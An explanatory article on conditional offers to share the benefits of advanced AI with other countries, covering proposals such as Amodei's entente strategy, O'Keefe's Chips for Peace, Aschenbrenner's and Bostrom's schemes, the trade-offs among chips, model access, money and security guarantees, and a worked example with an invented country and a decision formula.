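# Conditional offers to share the benefits of advanced AI with other nations

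## What the offer is and who has proposed it

A conditional benefit-sharing offer is a promise to give another country some of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) if it meets stated conditions. The gains might be medicines, cheap use of the best AI systems, money or military protection. In return, the country might have to refrain from competing to build the most powerful systems, adopt certain safety rules, or side with whoever makes the offer. Several writers published versions of the idea in 2024, and since December 2025 the United States has pursued a looser version through its Pax Silica partnership.

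Every such offer has five parts: the offering coalition, the recipient, the benefits, the conditions, and what happens if the recipient refuses. The offering coalition is a leading country or group of countries. The recipient may be a poor country with no AI industry or a rival that could build the most advanced AI itself, which today chiefly means China. A country that refuses is left with its fallback, meaning whatever it would have without the deal, and the coalition can leave that fallback alone or make it worse. Suppose a coalition offers a government cheap use of its best medical AI, provided that the government builds no competing system. If the government refuses, the country might go on buying AI on the open market as before, or the coalition might stop selling it chips. These are very different offers, even though the benefit and the condition are the same.

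### What a coalition can grant or withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips are physical goods made in few factories, so governments can ration them through export controls, which are rules that restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. Cullen O'Keefe estimated in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Most of the proposals below rely on this concentration.

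The models themselves are harder to ration. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access, which it can cut off at any time. If it instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), and the company cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded. A coalition that shares access therefore keeps leverage over the recipient that it would lose by sharing weights.

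Some of the proposals are about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, rather than today's models. They assume it will bring a decisive military advantage as well as wealth. If that is right, a country outside the deal risks military weakness as well as slower growth.

### The entente strategy

The best-known version is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization, and said the paper laid out roughly the same plan.

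Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by default. Better AI means better propaganda and surveillance, and autocrats rely on both. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. A coalition of them would first gain a lead, which might only need to be temporary, by securing the supply chain, scaling up its own AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use that lead to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. At the same time it would offer the carrot, distributing the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries would do better to accept too. They would give up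 competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits, and avoid a fight with "a superior foe".

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program to share civilian nuclear technology. If everything went well, he wrote, the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the position they held at the end of the Cold War.

Amodei gives the plan only a couple of paragraphs in a long essay and leaves most of the terms unspecified. He does not say which benefits the coalition would share, who would judge whether a country's support was sufficient, or what would happen to a country that neither joins nor competes. He does name one political condition, support for promoting democracy. A friendly democracy could meet it easily, but for a one-party state it could amount to helping to end its own rule. A few paragraphs later, Amodei hopes for AI tools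 that dictators cannot block and that would help dissidents and reformers everywhere. An autocratic rival that accepted the final bargain would be joining an order whose founders hope to see it lose power.

There is also a tension over whether sharing should depend on conditions at all. Earlier in the essay, writing about poverty, Amodei says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for everyone else. His goal is for the developing world to be healthier within five to ten years of powerful AI than the developed world is today, and he describes a "dream scenario" in which its economies grow by 20 percent a year. But if rich countries owe these gains to poor ones, it would be wrong for a coalition to withhold them from a poor country that declines to support its strategy. The coalition could then offer as an incentive only benefits beyond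 those it owes, and Amodei does not say how large these would be.

The same tension appears in what he wrote about China in January 2025. In a footnote that 404 Media quoted in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he said the goal was not to deny China or any other authoritarian country the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. That sounds more like a duty than a bargain, whereas in the 2024 plan adversaries get all the benefits in return for giving up the competition.

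Critics have objected to the strategy as a whole. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, and reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Those names leave out the shared benefits, so a recipient that hears them has little reason to think of the plan as an offer.

### Other terms for other recipients

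O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, published his proposal three months before Amodei's essay. Most of what he asks concerns safety. Member states would regulate frontier AI within their borders to a common standard, aimed narrowly at global catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over AI agents. They would monitor the largest compute providers to find the developers the rules apply to. They would also work together to keep high-risk systems from nonmembers, using tools such as export controls and cybersecurity requirements. In exchange, the states that stand to gain most from AI would pay into programs that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. These benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and non-proliferation would stop outsiders from undercutting the countries that follow them.

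This scheme also binds the countries making the offer. The United States would have to hold its own companies to the standard it asks of the newest member, whereas Amodei's sketch places no duty on the coalition beyond sharing. O'Keefe would also give likely recipients a leading part in deciding which benefits they want. The agreement still relies on the power of the United States and its allies to cut off noncomplying states, including those that refuse to join, from the supply of chips and data centers. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and cut off too. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the package, but he leaves undecided whether that includes non-democracies. He concedes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

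Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* builds on O'Keefe's proposal and considers what the US government could get in exchange for sharing benefits. Justen is unsure what the right international agreement would look like, so he describes two outcomes that he finds plausibly good. One is O'Keefe's safety coalition. The other is an American lead secure enough that the leading project is not in a close race and could slow down for safety work.

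To protect that lead, the United States would ask for different things from different recipients. It might give a competitor narrow AI models that are useful mainly for defense, and ask in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. It might offer Taiwan more protection and money in return for a secure supply of critical inputs. Key states in the supply chain might also agree to tighten export controls against competitors, which would mean one recipient helping to put pressure on another.

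Justen doubts that benefits alone would secure the largest concessions. He distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two sides roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. He admits that the line is blurry, since enough money given irrevocably is also power. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would accept the concession, keep sole control of the technology and give little in return. In a tense period, China might even prefer to attack American data centers first. To get agreement, the United States might have to hand over model weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over important decisions about developing and deploying its AI. If Justen is right, the last step of the entente strategy seems to offer too little,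 because an adversary would give up competing without getting any share of control. He also notes that states expecting large benefits for slowing down may speed up first, to have more to bargain with.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a version centered on superintelligence in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building it. The chapter *IV. The Project* describes a tight alliance of democracies that would develop the technology together, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries contributing researchers, chips and industry. He compares it to the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons.

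The alliance would also make an offer to countries outside it, whether or not they were democracies. They would get a share of what superintelligence brings in peaceful uses, and a promise that the alliance would not use it to attack them. In return, these countries would refrain from superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about how they deploy AI, and accept restrictions on uses that could be military as well as civilian. These terms are stricter than O'Keefe's, which allow a member to build frontier AI if it follows the rules. But a country that could never have afforded a superintelligence project would give up little by agreeing, and the promise of non-aggression may be worth more to it than the technology.

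In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal last, and only once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful because, if a lead of a few months could settle the contest, each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. He argues that once adversaries knew they had lost, they would have to negotiate, and that a deal would avert a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. Adversaries would get noninterference in their affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety norms.

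A promise not to interfere is a real concession, and one that a coalition devoted to promoting democracy could hardly make. The Chinese government would probably value it more than any medicine. But the promise matters most after one side has won, when the loser has very little power left to enforce it.

### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei returned to the contest with autocracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. His first defense against AI-enabled autocracy is not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. He calls this perhaps the most important single action available. Next, he wants democracies to use AI to resist autocracies. He writes that a coalition of the United States and its allies with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also asks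 for firm limits on what democratic governments do with AI at home, an international taboo against the worst uses, and close scrutiny of AI companies.

The essay mentions neither the offer to share AI's benefits nor the final bargain with adversaries, though Amodei does not retract them. The omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he presents the essay as a counterpart to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which covered the benefits. His comments about rivals are stronger evidence. He wants democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he entertains the view that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The same coalition seems unlikely to offer Beijing terms that Beijing would trust.

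He also describes himself as "generally a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI", though he treats biological weapons as a possible exception because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Near the end he says that he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its value and the lack of meaningful enforcement. That judgment concerns a mutual halt, so it does not strictly rule out a bargain with an adversary that has already fallen behind. But Amodei expects chip denial to work for only a few years, after which China will make its own chips. Any offer that relies on the lead has to be made and accepted within that time.

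By September 2026 he had changed his position on one point. In January he had called substantially slowing the technology untenable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower improvement of AI models so that risk prevention could keep up. Readers disagreed about what he wanted from China, and officials in Beijing could disagree as much. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), understood him to be saying that collaboration with China would buy time for safety, and objected that China was unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, read the same essay as a case for overwhelming American advantage.

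### Three questions for any offer

Anyone designing or responding to such an offer needs to ask whether it is credible, whether it is enforceable and whether it is coercive.

Recipients worry that the offer won't be honored. Justen warns that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to break nearly all its existing commitments with little harm to itself, and that other states that foresee this may turn down even deals they would otherwise want. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the promiser will later have reason to break it.

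To enforce the conditions, the offering coalition needs to know whether recipients are keeping to them. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring can work without placing a greater burden on states and their citizens than they would accept. He also notes that a recipient might take the shared chips and weights and then leave the agreement. Keeping the ability to switch off access at will reduces that risk, but it makes the coalition's promise to share harder to believe.

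Whether an offer is coercive depends on whether the coalition makes a country worse off for refusing. A country that refuses is no worse off than before if the coalition only withholds a gift, but it is worse off if the coalition cuts off chips it could previously buy or confronts it with a superior army. In the entente strategy, the adversary accepts partly to avoid a war it would lose, so its acceptance would not show that the deal had left it better off than if nobody had made the offer.

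## Choosing what to share and what to ask in return

A good starting point for choosing what to share is the classification in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It sorts benefits by where they arise in the production of AI. A coalition can share the resources used to build models, access to the finished models, or the money the models earn. The classification covers benefits given as charity as well as those offered in a bargain. It leaves out security guarantees and includes shares in AI companies only in a small way, though a recipient may want both.

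Four things matter about any benefit: its value to the recipient, the danger if someone misuses it, what the giver gives up to provide it, and how easily the giver can take it back. The value depends on what the recipient could get without a deal, so a coalition gains little leverage by offering a country what an American company was already about to sell it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should treat its AI exports program as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

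### Chips, people and methods

Compute is the most flexible of the development resources. A recipient can use it to train a model, adapt someone else's or run applications. The coalition can provide the chips themselves or time on chips in a data center that one of its own companies runs. In a quarrel, a recipient can go on using chips in its own buildings but can lose rented access the same day. The provider benefits from being able to grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage of cloud computing.

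The United States combined the two in a November 2026 deal with Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The benefit is permission to buy the chips, in sales worth tens of billions of dollars. This costs the American taxpayer very little, but chips are scarce, and American developers cannot use the ones QAI buys. Dennis and colleagues note that moving chips away from the leading developers might slow progress at the frontier, which could delay benefits for the recipients too.

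A country with enough chips could also train a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing technology can also backfire by increasing competition. A country that had thought itself too far behind to compete may find the gap narrower and join the race.

Training engineers is cheaper and fairly safe, and nobody can take back what they have learned, but they may leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there, so a training program that doesn't lead to local jobs may mostly supply staff to the giver's own companies. Datasets in neglected languages help local developers build products for their own markets. Companies guard their training methods as trade secrets, and a recipient without much compute could do little with those methods anyway.

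Each of these resources is less useful without the others. A country without engineers or steady electricity can do little with chips. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of people were online in 2023. In such places, cables and power lines may help more than chips, and they are among the safest things a coalition can give.

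### Access to models

A recipient can use a model through an application such as a chatbot, through an API (an interface that lets the recipient's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), or by downloading the weights. Access saves the recipient the cost of building a model and brings the developer customers.

Most countries can already buy such access, so today a coalition would mainly be offering a lower price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which over a year came to at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. But the price of using a model of given quality was falling fast, so a discount may lose much of its value during a long agreement. Existing funding for this kind of help is small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million to help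 countries buy access to American AI.

If governments keep the most powerful models off the market, access becomes a benefit they can share. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen lists ways to limit that access. The United States could offer a model one to three generations old, a narrow model for healthcare or logistics, or a general model that runs slowly and under monitoring. It could also filter the model's answers. Most of these limits make access safer for the giver by making it less useful to the recipient. Narrow models are a partial exception, because a diagnostic tool that cannot write malware is just as useful to a hospital.

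With open weights, the recipient can run a model on its own machines, adapt it to its own languages and keep it whatever happens. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says one benefit of open release is that communities in developing regions can study and adapt frontier AI. But the coalition cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. It also cannot reserve open weights for countries that accept its conditions, so they give it little bargaining power. It could share the weights privately with one government, but one leak would make them available to everyone.

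### Money, protection and ownership

Money is worth more to most recipients than goods of the same price, since they can spend it on AI or on something they need more. But the giver bears the whole cost, which its voters notice. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be skeptical of new promises, partly because of this record.

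Promises to share future profits are weaker still. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit now to donating part of their profits above some very high threshold. Signing costs a company nothing, but it would owe a great deal if its profits ever passed far beyond that threshold. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns in a similar spirit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. A recipient should value a payment this year far more than a promised share of future profits.

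Security assurances may matter more than any technology to a country with a dangerous neighbor. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several options, including help with cyber-defense, early-warning systems and, in extreme cases, protection under the American nuclear umbrella. It also lists promises of restraint, such as not building AI with certain offensive capabilities. Sharing defensive tools can benefit the giver too. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit could hurt everyone. A promise to defend another country is a small burden until war comes, when it may become a heavy one. The coalition will therefore be most tempted to break the promise just when the recipient needs it.

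A coalition can also offer part ownership of the companies that build AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines one or more companies, probably American, that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The companies would sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments and even rivals, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country.

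Bostrom, a philosopher, would partly separate profits from control by creating classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes, such as 1, 10 or 1,000 each. Suppose a company issues a billion one-vote shares and a million thousand-vote shares. A government that buys a fifth of the one-vote shares gets about 20 percent of the profits and 10 percent of the votes. The holders of the thousand-vote shares have half the votes but get about 0.1 percent of the profits.

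Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the company might sell the thousand-vote shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom suggests that the United States could also offer the right to buy thousand-vote shares in exchange for other things, such as help restricting chip exports. Under his scheme, any country can share in the profits without meeting a condition, and a country that cooperates can also buy more voting power.

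Shares cost the giver little because the recipient pays for them, but this also limits their value as a benefit. Bostrom concedes that poor countries would have very little influence per person, though he argues that the result would still be less unequal than a purely American national project. Shares also bring money rather than technology, and the United States could refuse to export the best systems even to a country that owned a fifth of the company making them. Bostrom accepts that rivals might keep their own programs going for this reason, and that a chance to invest is at present "certainly not enough" to make them stop.

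Property law protects foreign shareholders in an AI company better than diplomacy protects recipients of aid. Still, a government that thought its security was at stake might nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests putting some data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation.

### Leverage against reassurance

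For a middle-income recipient with no frontier program, the main benefits compare roughly as follows.

| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Danger if someone misuses it | Cost to the giver | How easily the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | High with skilled staff | Medium, since the provider can watch for misuse | Medium | Within a day |
| Chips in the recipient's own buildings | High with skilled staff and power | High in large numbers | Low if the recipient pays, apart from scarcity | Easy before delivery, very hard after |
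| Training and datasets | Medium, since people may emigrate | Low | Low | Impossible |
| Training methods | Low without compute | High | High | Impossible |
| Power lines and internet cables | High where they are scarce | Low | High | Impossible after construction |
| API access to general models | High, but falls with market prices | Medium, since the provider can filter answers | Low | Within a day |
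| Narrow models for health or farming | Medium to high | Low | Low | Easy online, impossible if the recipient has a copy |
| Open weights | High, but not exclusive | High for the most capable models | High in lost sales and leverage | Impossible |
| Money | High | Low | High | Easy before payment, very hard after |
| Defense guarantee | Very high under threat, otherwise low | Low, though it may embolden the recipient | Low in peace, very high in war | Easy, by a political decision |
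| Company shares | Depends on the price and votes | Low | Low | Hard, but possible by seizure or sanctions |

The coalition takes the least risk when it shares benefits that it can switch off. If the recipient breaks the agreement, or criminals get hold of its account, the coalition can cut access and will have lost little. But the recipient knows that the coalition could also cut access for other reasons, such as a trade dispute or a change of president. In *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), the T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. Benefits that the recipient would keep after a quarrel reassure it most, but they give the coalition no leverage over the recipient's later behavior.

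This trade-off is most severe for model weights and large stocks of chips, which are both dangerous and hard to recover. A fiber cable or a grant that has been paid out is just as hard to recover, but the worst a recipient can do is keep it and leave the agreement. A coalition can therefore reassure recipients by giving them money and infrastructure while keeping its most powerful models behind an API. It loses some leverage this way but avoids giving dangerous technology to a country that may later turn against it.

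### What to ask for

The least demanding condition is a safety standard. If it covers only frontier models, as O'Keefe proposes, a country without frontier developers pays for a small regulator and gives up the chance to use laxer rules to attract developers. A standard for every AI product would be far more burdensome, because local startups would have to follow rules meant for the world's largest companies.

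The next set of conditions protects the chips and models themselves. The Qatar deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the U.S. Department of Commerce will monitor compliance. The recipient pays for guards and audits and gives up some privacy, since a foreign agency may learn who uses the country's largest computers and perhaps what for. Dennis and colleagues worry that monitoring devices in shared compute would limit a country's freedom to use it for its own goals. The recipient can at least see the reason for these conditions, since they protect what the coalition is giving.

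Export controls against third countries reduce the recipient's trade. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 requiring data centers and chip exporters to check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo owns or controls their customers. China is under such an embargo, so a data center in Southeast Asia may have to turn away Chinese companies. A government that imposed such controls itself would also risk retaliation. If China is its largest trading partner, that risk could outweigh all the package's benefits.

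The burden of having to use one supplier starts small and grows each year. As ministries build their records and software around one company's cloud, switching to another provider becomes harder and the company can raise its prices. The recipient's alternatives to the deal get worse over time, even if nobody intends that. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms can stop a country from building its own technology. They cite as a precedent technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, where restrictive patent and licensing terms made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

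Political support is harder to value, because nobody can list in advance everything it includes. A coalition might want a vote on AI rules at the United Nations this year and a vote on something unrelated next year. Amodei's condition, support for promoting democracy, is just as open-ended. Governments may prefer to leave such a condition unwritten, but that is worse for the recipient, which then has no way to show that it has done enough.

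The most demanding condition is that a country give up its national frontier program. Most countries could never have afforded one alone, but some could have built one with others, and accepting the condition would rule that out. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent, but concludes that mid-sized powers could feasibly develop competitive frontier models by pooling their compute, talent and data.

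If a recipient promises not to do training runs above a fixed amount of compute, the ban might cover only the best models today but quite ordinary ones in ten years. The recipient should ask for a limit that rises with the compute used to train frontier models.

### Safety as part of the benefit

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, has three pillars. The first redistributes the money that AI earns, the second transfers technology and builds countries' ability to use it, and the third, non-proliferation, keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. The paper defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains and access to them "under conditions of safety". On that definition, a limit on dangerous capabilities is part of sharing well rather than something the recipient gives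 in return, and loyalty to the giver is not a condition. Because countries start from different places, the paper also outlines what developing countries need to have ready.

A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), suggests mechanisms for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, including a patent pool for important AI techniques, like those that widened access to medicines, and a public AI infrastructure with a first hub on India's national supercomputers. The hub would provide compute credits, host multilingual models, and train developers and government teams from partner countries. India would then be sharing benefits itself, and its partners would have an alternative if they disliked an American offer.

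The pillars conflict on one point, open-weight models. The same piece recommends that governments commit to them, but nobody can enforce a safety condition on a model that is already in circulation. Non-proliferation therefore has to come before release, when the developer decides whether the model is safe enough to publish.

### A package for an invented country

Talvera is a hypothetical country with 50 million people and an average income of $8,000 a year. It has good universities, a few AI startups and no frontier program, and its largest trading partner is China. An American-led coalition offers it a four-year package. The chips are split in the same proportion as Qatar's, and the values, which are invented, count only what Talvera gains over market terms.

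| What Talvera gets | Value per year | What happens if the coalition pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted API access for hospitals, schools and ministries | $300 million | It stops the same day |
| Discounted time on 10,000 chips in data centers that an American company runs | $100 million | It stops the same day |
| Warnings of cyberattacks and help in stopping them | $50 million | They stop the same day |
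| Permission for a national company to buy 5,000 chips | $50 million | Deliveries stop, but chips already in Talvera keep working |
| Grants for power lines and fiber cables | $250 million | Payments stop, but Talvera keeps what it has built |
| Training for engineers | $50 million | Courses stop, but graduates keep their skills |

In return, Talvera adopts a safety standard for frontier models, lets American inspectors check the chips, and bars data-center customers with Chinese owners. Its ministries use one American cloud company for ten years. Talvera also promises not to train a frontier model. The agreement contains no political conditions.

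Of the $800 million a year, $450 million could stop within a day. The chip deliveries could stop almost as fast, even if Talvera did nothing wrong. Johnson reports that the November 2026 rule also requires new licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to other countries. The government gave no prior notice, and companies with pending or ongoing sales got 90 days to get the licenses.

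Talvera would need longer to undo its own concessions. It could repeal the safety law in a few months and readmit its Chinese customers at once, if they still wanted to come back. But moving the ministries to another cloud might take two years, and researchers who emigrated because the country had no frontier program might never return. The cloud commitment also lasts six years longer than the benefits Talvera receives in return.

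Suppose a new American president ends the deal after two years. Talvera keeps $500 million of cables and power lines, several classes of engineers and whatever chips have arrived. But its hospitals immediately lose their AI, perhaps after reorganizing their work around it.

Whether Talvera should sign depends on its fallback, but its negotiators could improve the terms in any case. They could insist that the cloud commitment end when the benefits do. They could also ask to turn $150 million of the yearly API discount into grants, which would cut the amount that can be withdrawn in a day from $450 million to $300 million. The coalition would probably resist, because a grant costs it cash, while a discount costs it mainly forgone revenue. A cheaper protection, which needs no concession from anyone, would be for Talvera's national company to keep an open-weight model ready on its own 5,000 chips.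 The hospitals would then have a worse service instead of none if the API were cut off.

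## Working out whether a country outside the race gains by accepting

Most countries could not build a frontier model whether or not they signed an agreement. Such a country should accept an offer if it can expect to end up better off than by refusing, after allowing for the chance that the coalition later cuts it off. In symbols, it should accept if

rB − (1 − r)L − C > F

B is the benefit while access lasts, and r is the chance that access lasts for the whole agreement. L is the net loss if the coalition cuts off access after the country has come to depend on it. C is what the country gives up to meet the condition, and F is the value of its fallback. B, L, C and F are in the same units, measured relative to having no advanced AI.

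With the illustrative values B = 10, L = 8, C = 1 and F = 6, the left side is 18r − 9, which exceeds 6 only if r is above about 0.83. If access were guaranteed, the country would gain 3 units by accepting, but with an 80 percent chance of keeping access it should refuse.

Suppose the country keeps a backup ready, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model on its own machines, and this cuts L to 2. The threshold then falls to 0.75. The backup also costs money, and it is worth at most the expected loss it prevents, (1 − r) × 6. Talvera, the invented country in the last section, gains $800 million a year over market terms. This corresponds to B − F, or 4 units, so one unit is $200 million. If Talvera put r at 0.85, a backup would be worth up to 0.9 units, or $180 million a year.

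Rearranging the inequality gives r > (F + C + L) / (B + L), which shows how far each term moves the threshold.

| Change from the first example | Access must be likelier than this to last |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| A backup cuts L from 8 to 2 | 0.75 |
| The country can return to its fallback at once and at no cost (L = −6) | 0.25 |
| The fallback improves from 6 to 8 | 0.94 |
| The fallback improves to 9 | 1, so even guaranteed access is not worth it |

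L is negative in the third case because a country that loses access but goes straight back to its fallback still has something worth 6. That country can accept quite an unreliable promise, since it loses little by trying the deal.

Because r covers the whole agreement, the yearly risk of losing access must be much lower in a long agreement than in a short one. A threshold of 0.83 allows a yearly risk of about 4.5 percent over four years, but only 1.8 percent over ten. The test is also crude because it treats losing access in the first month the same as losing it in the last, and an interruption of a few weeks the same as a permanent loss.

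### What a country could have without the deal

If a country declines an offer of access to models, its fallback is mostly an open-weight model or a cheap commercial one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Several earlier flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

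Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be a better guide to how an open model would handle a ministry's own work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. All these figures compare open models with the best ones on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have had equally strong models in private before those went on sale.

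How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, so the closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. For tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, either kind is good enough. Most of the tasks a school system or a health ministry wants AI to do are probably shorter than that, so for these uses F is close to B. A national cyber-defense agency may have a much worse fallback, because its attackers could be using better models than it has.

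Falling prices also improve a country's fallback if it declines the offer. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, they fall by 32 percent a quarter.

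This trend changes what a poor country can afford. At 2024 prices, moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If the trend applied to that model, the same use at the same quality would cost about 11 cents a month two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The trend is also for a fixed level of performance, so it helps less if a country wants the newest model every year, and it doesn't lower the cost of paying people to check the model's work.

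Falling prices would also reduce the value of Talvera's discount on API access, which is $300 million in the first year. If the discount is a fixed percentage off a fixed set of services and the market price falls 13-fold, it will be worth $23 million in the second year. Talvera should ask for a budget that it can spend on whatever model is best at the time.

The fallback could also get worse. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. If developers stopped releasing weights, the existing copies would fall further behind each month. A condition barring Chinese models from government systems would also nearly double the lag of the backup a recipient could prepare, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3. That would raise L without changing F.

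Countries also have more suppliers to choose from than they used to. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) points to the growing technology offerings of China, India and the Gulf states. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. A coalition that expects these developers to choose by political alignment may be overestimating how much they value its models.

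### Whether markets make the offer redundant

If the gains from AI will spread through ordinary trade, an offer to share them adds little. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times in total, and most people will not need to develop their own model to benefit from AI. If the objection is right, F is at least B − C in the test, and even a completely reliable promise would not make the deal worth accepting.

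For everyday use of models, the objection looks mostly right at present. The lag is short, prices are falling, and a recipient should give up very little for permission to buy what is already on sale. That could change if the strongest models are no longer sold. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". It predicts that if progress is fast and the premium is large, Washington will sharply restrict access to the most powerful systems, as Washington briefly did in June 2026. When progress is faster, the same lag in months also means a bigger gap in ability.

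A country that eventually gets every AI capability, but always four months late, could still lose a good deal if each newly possible task is worth much more than the last. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

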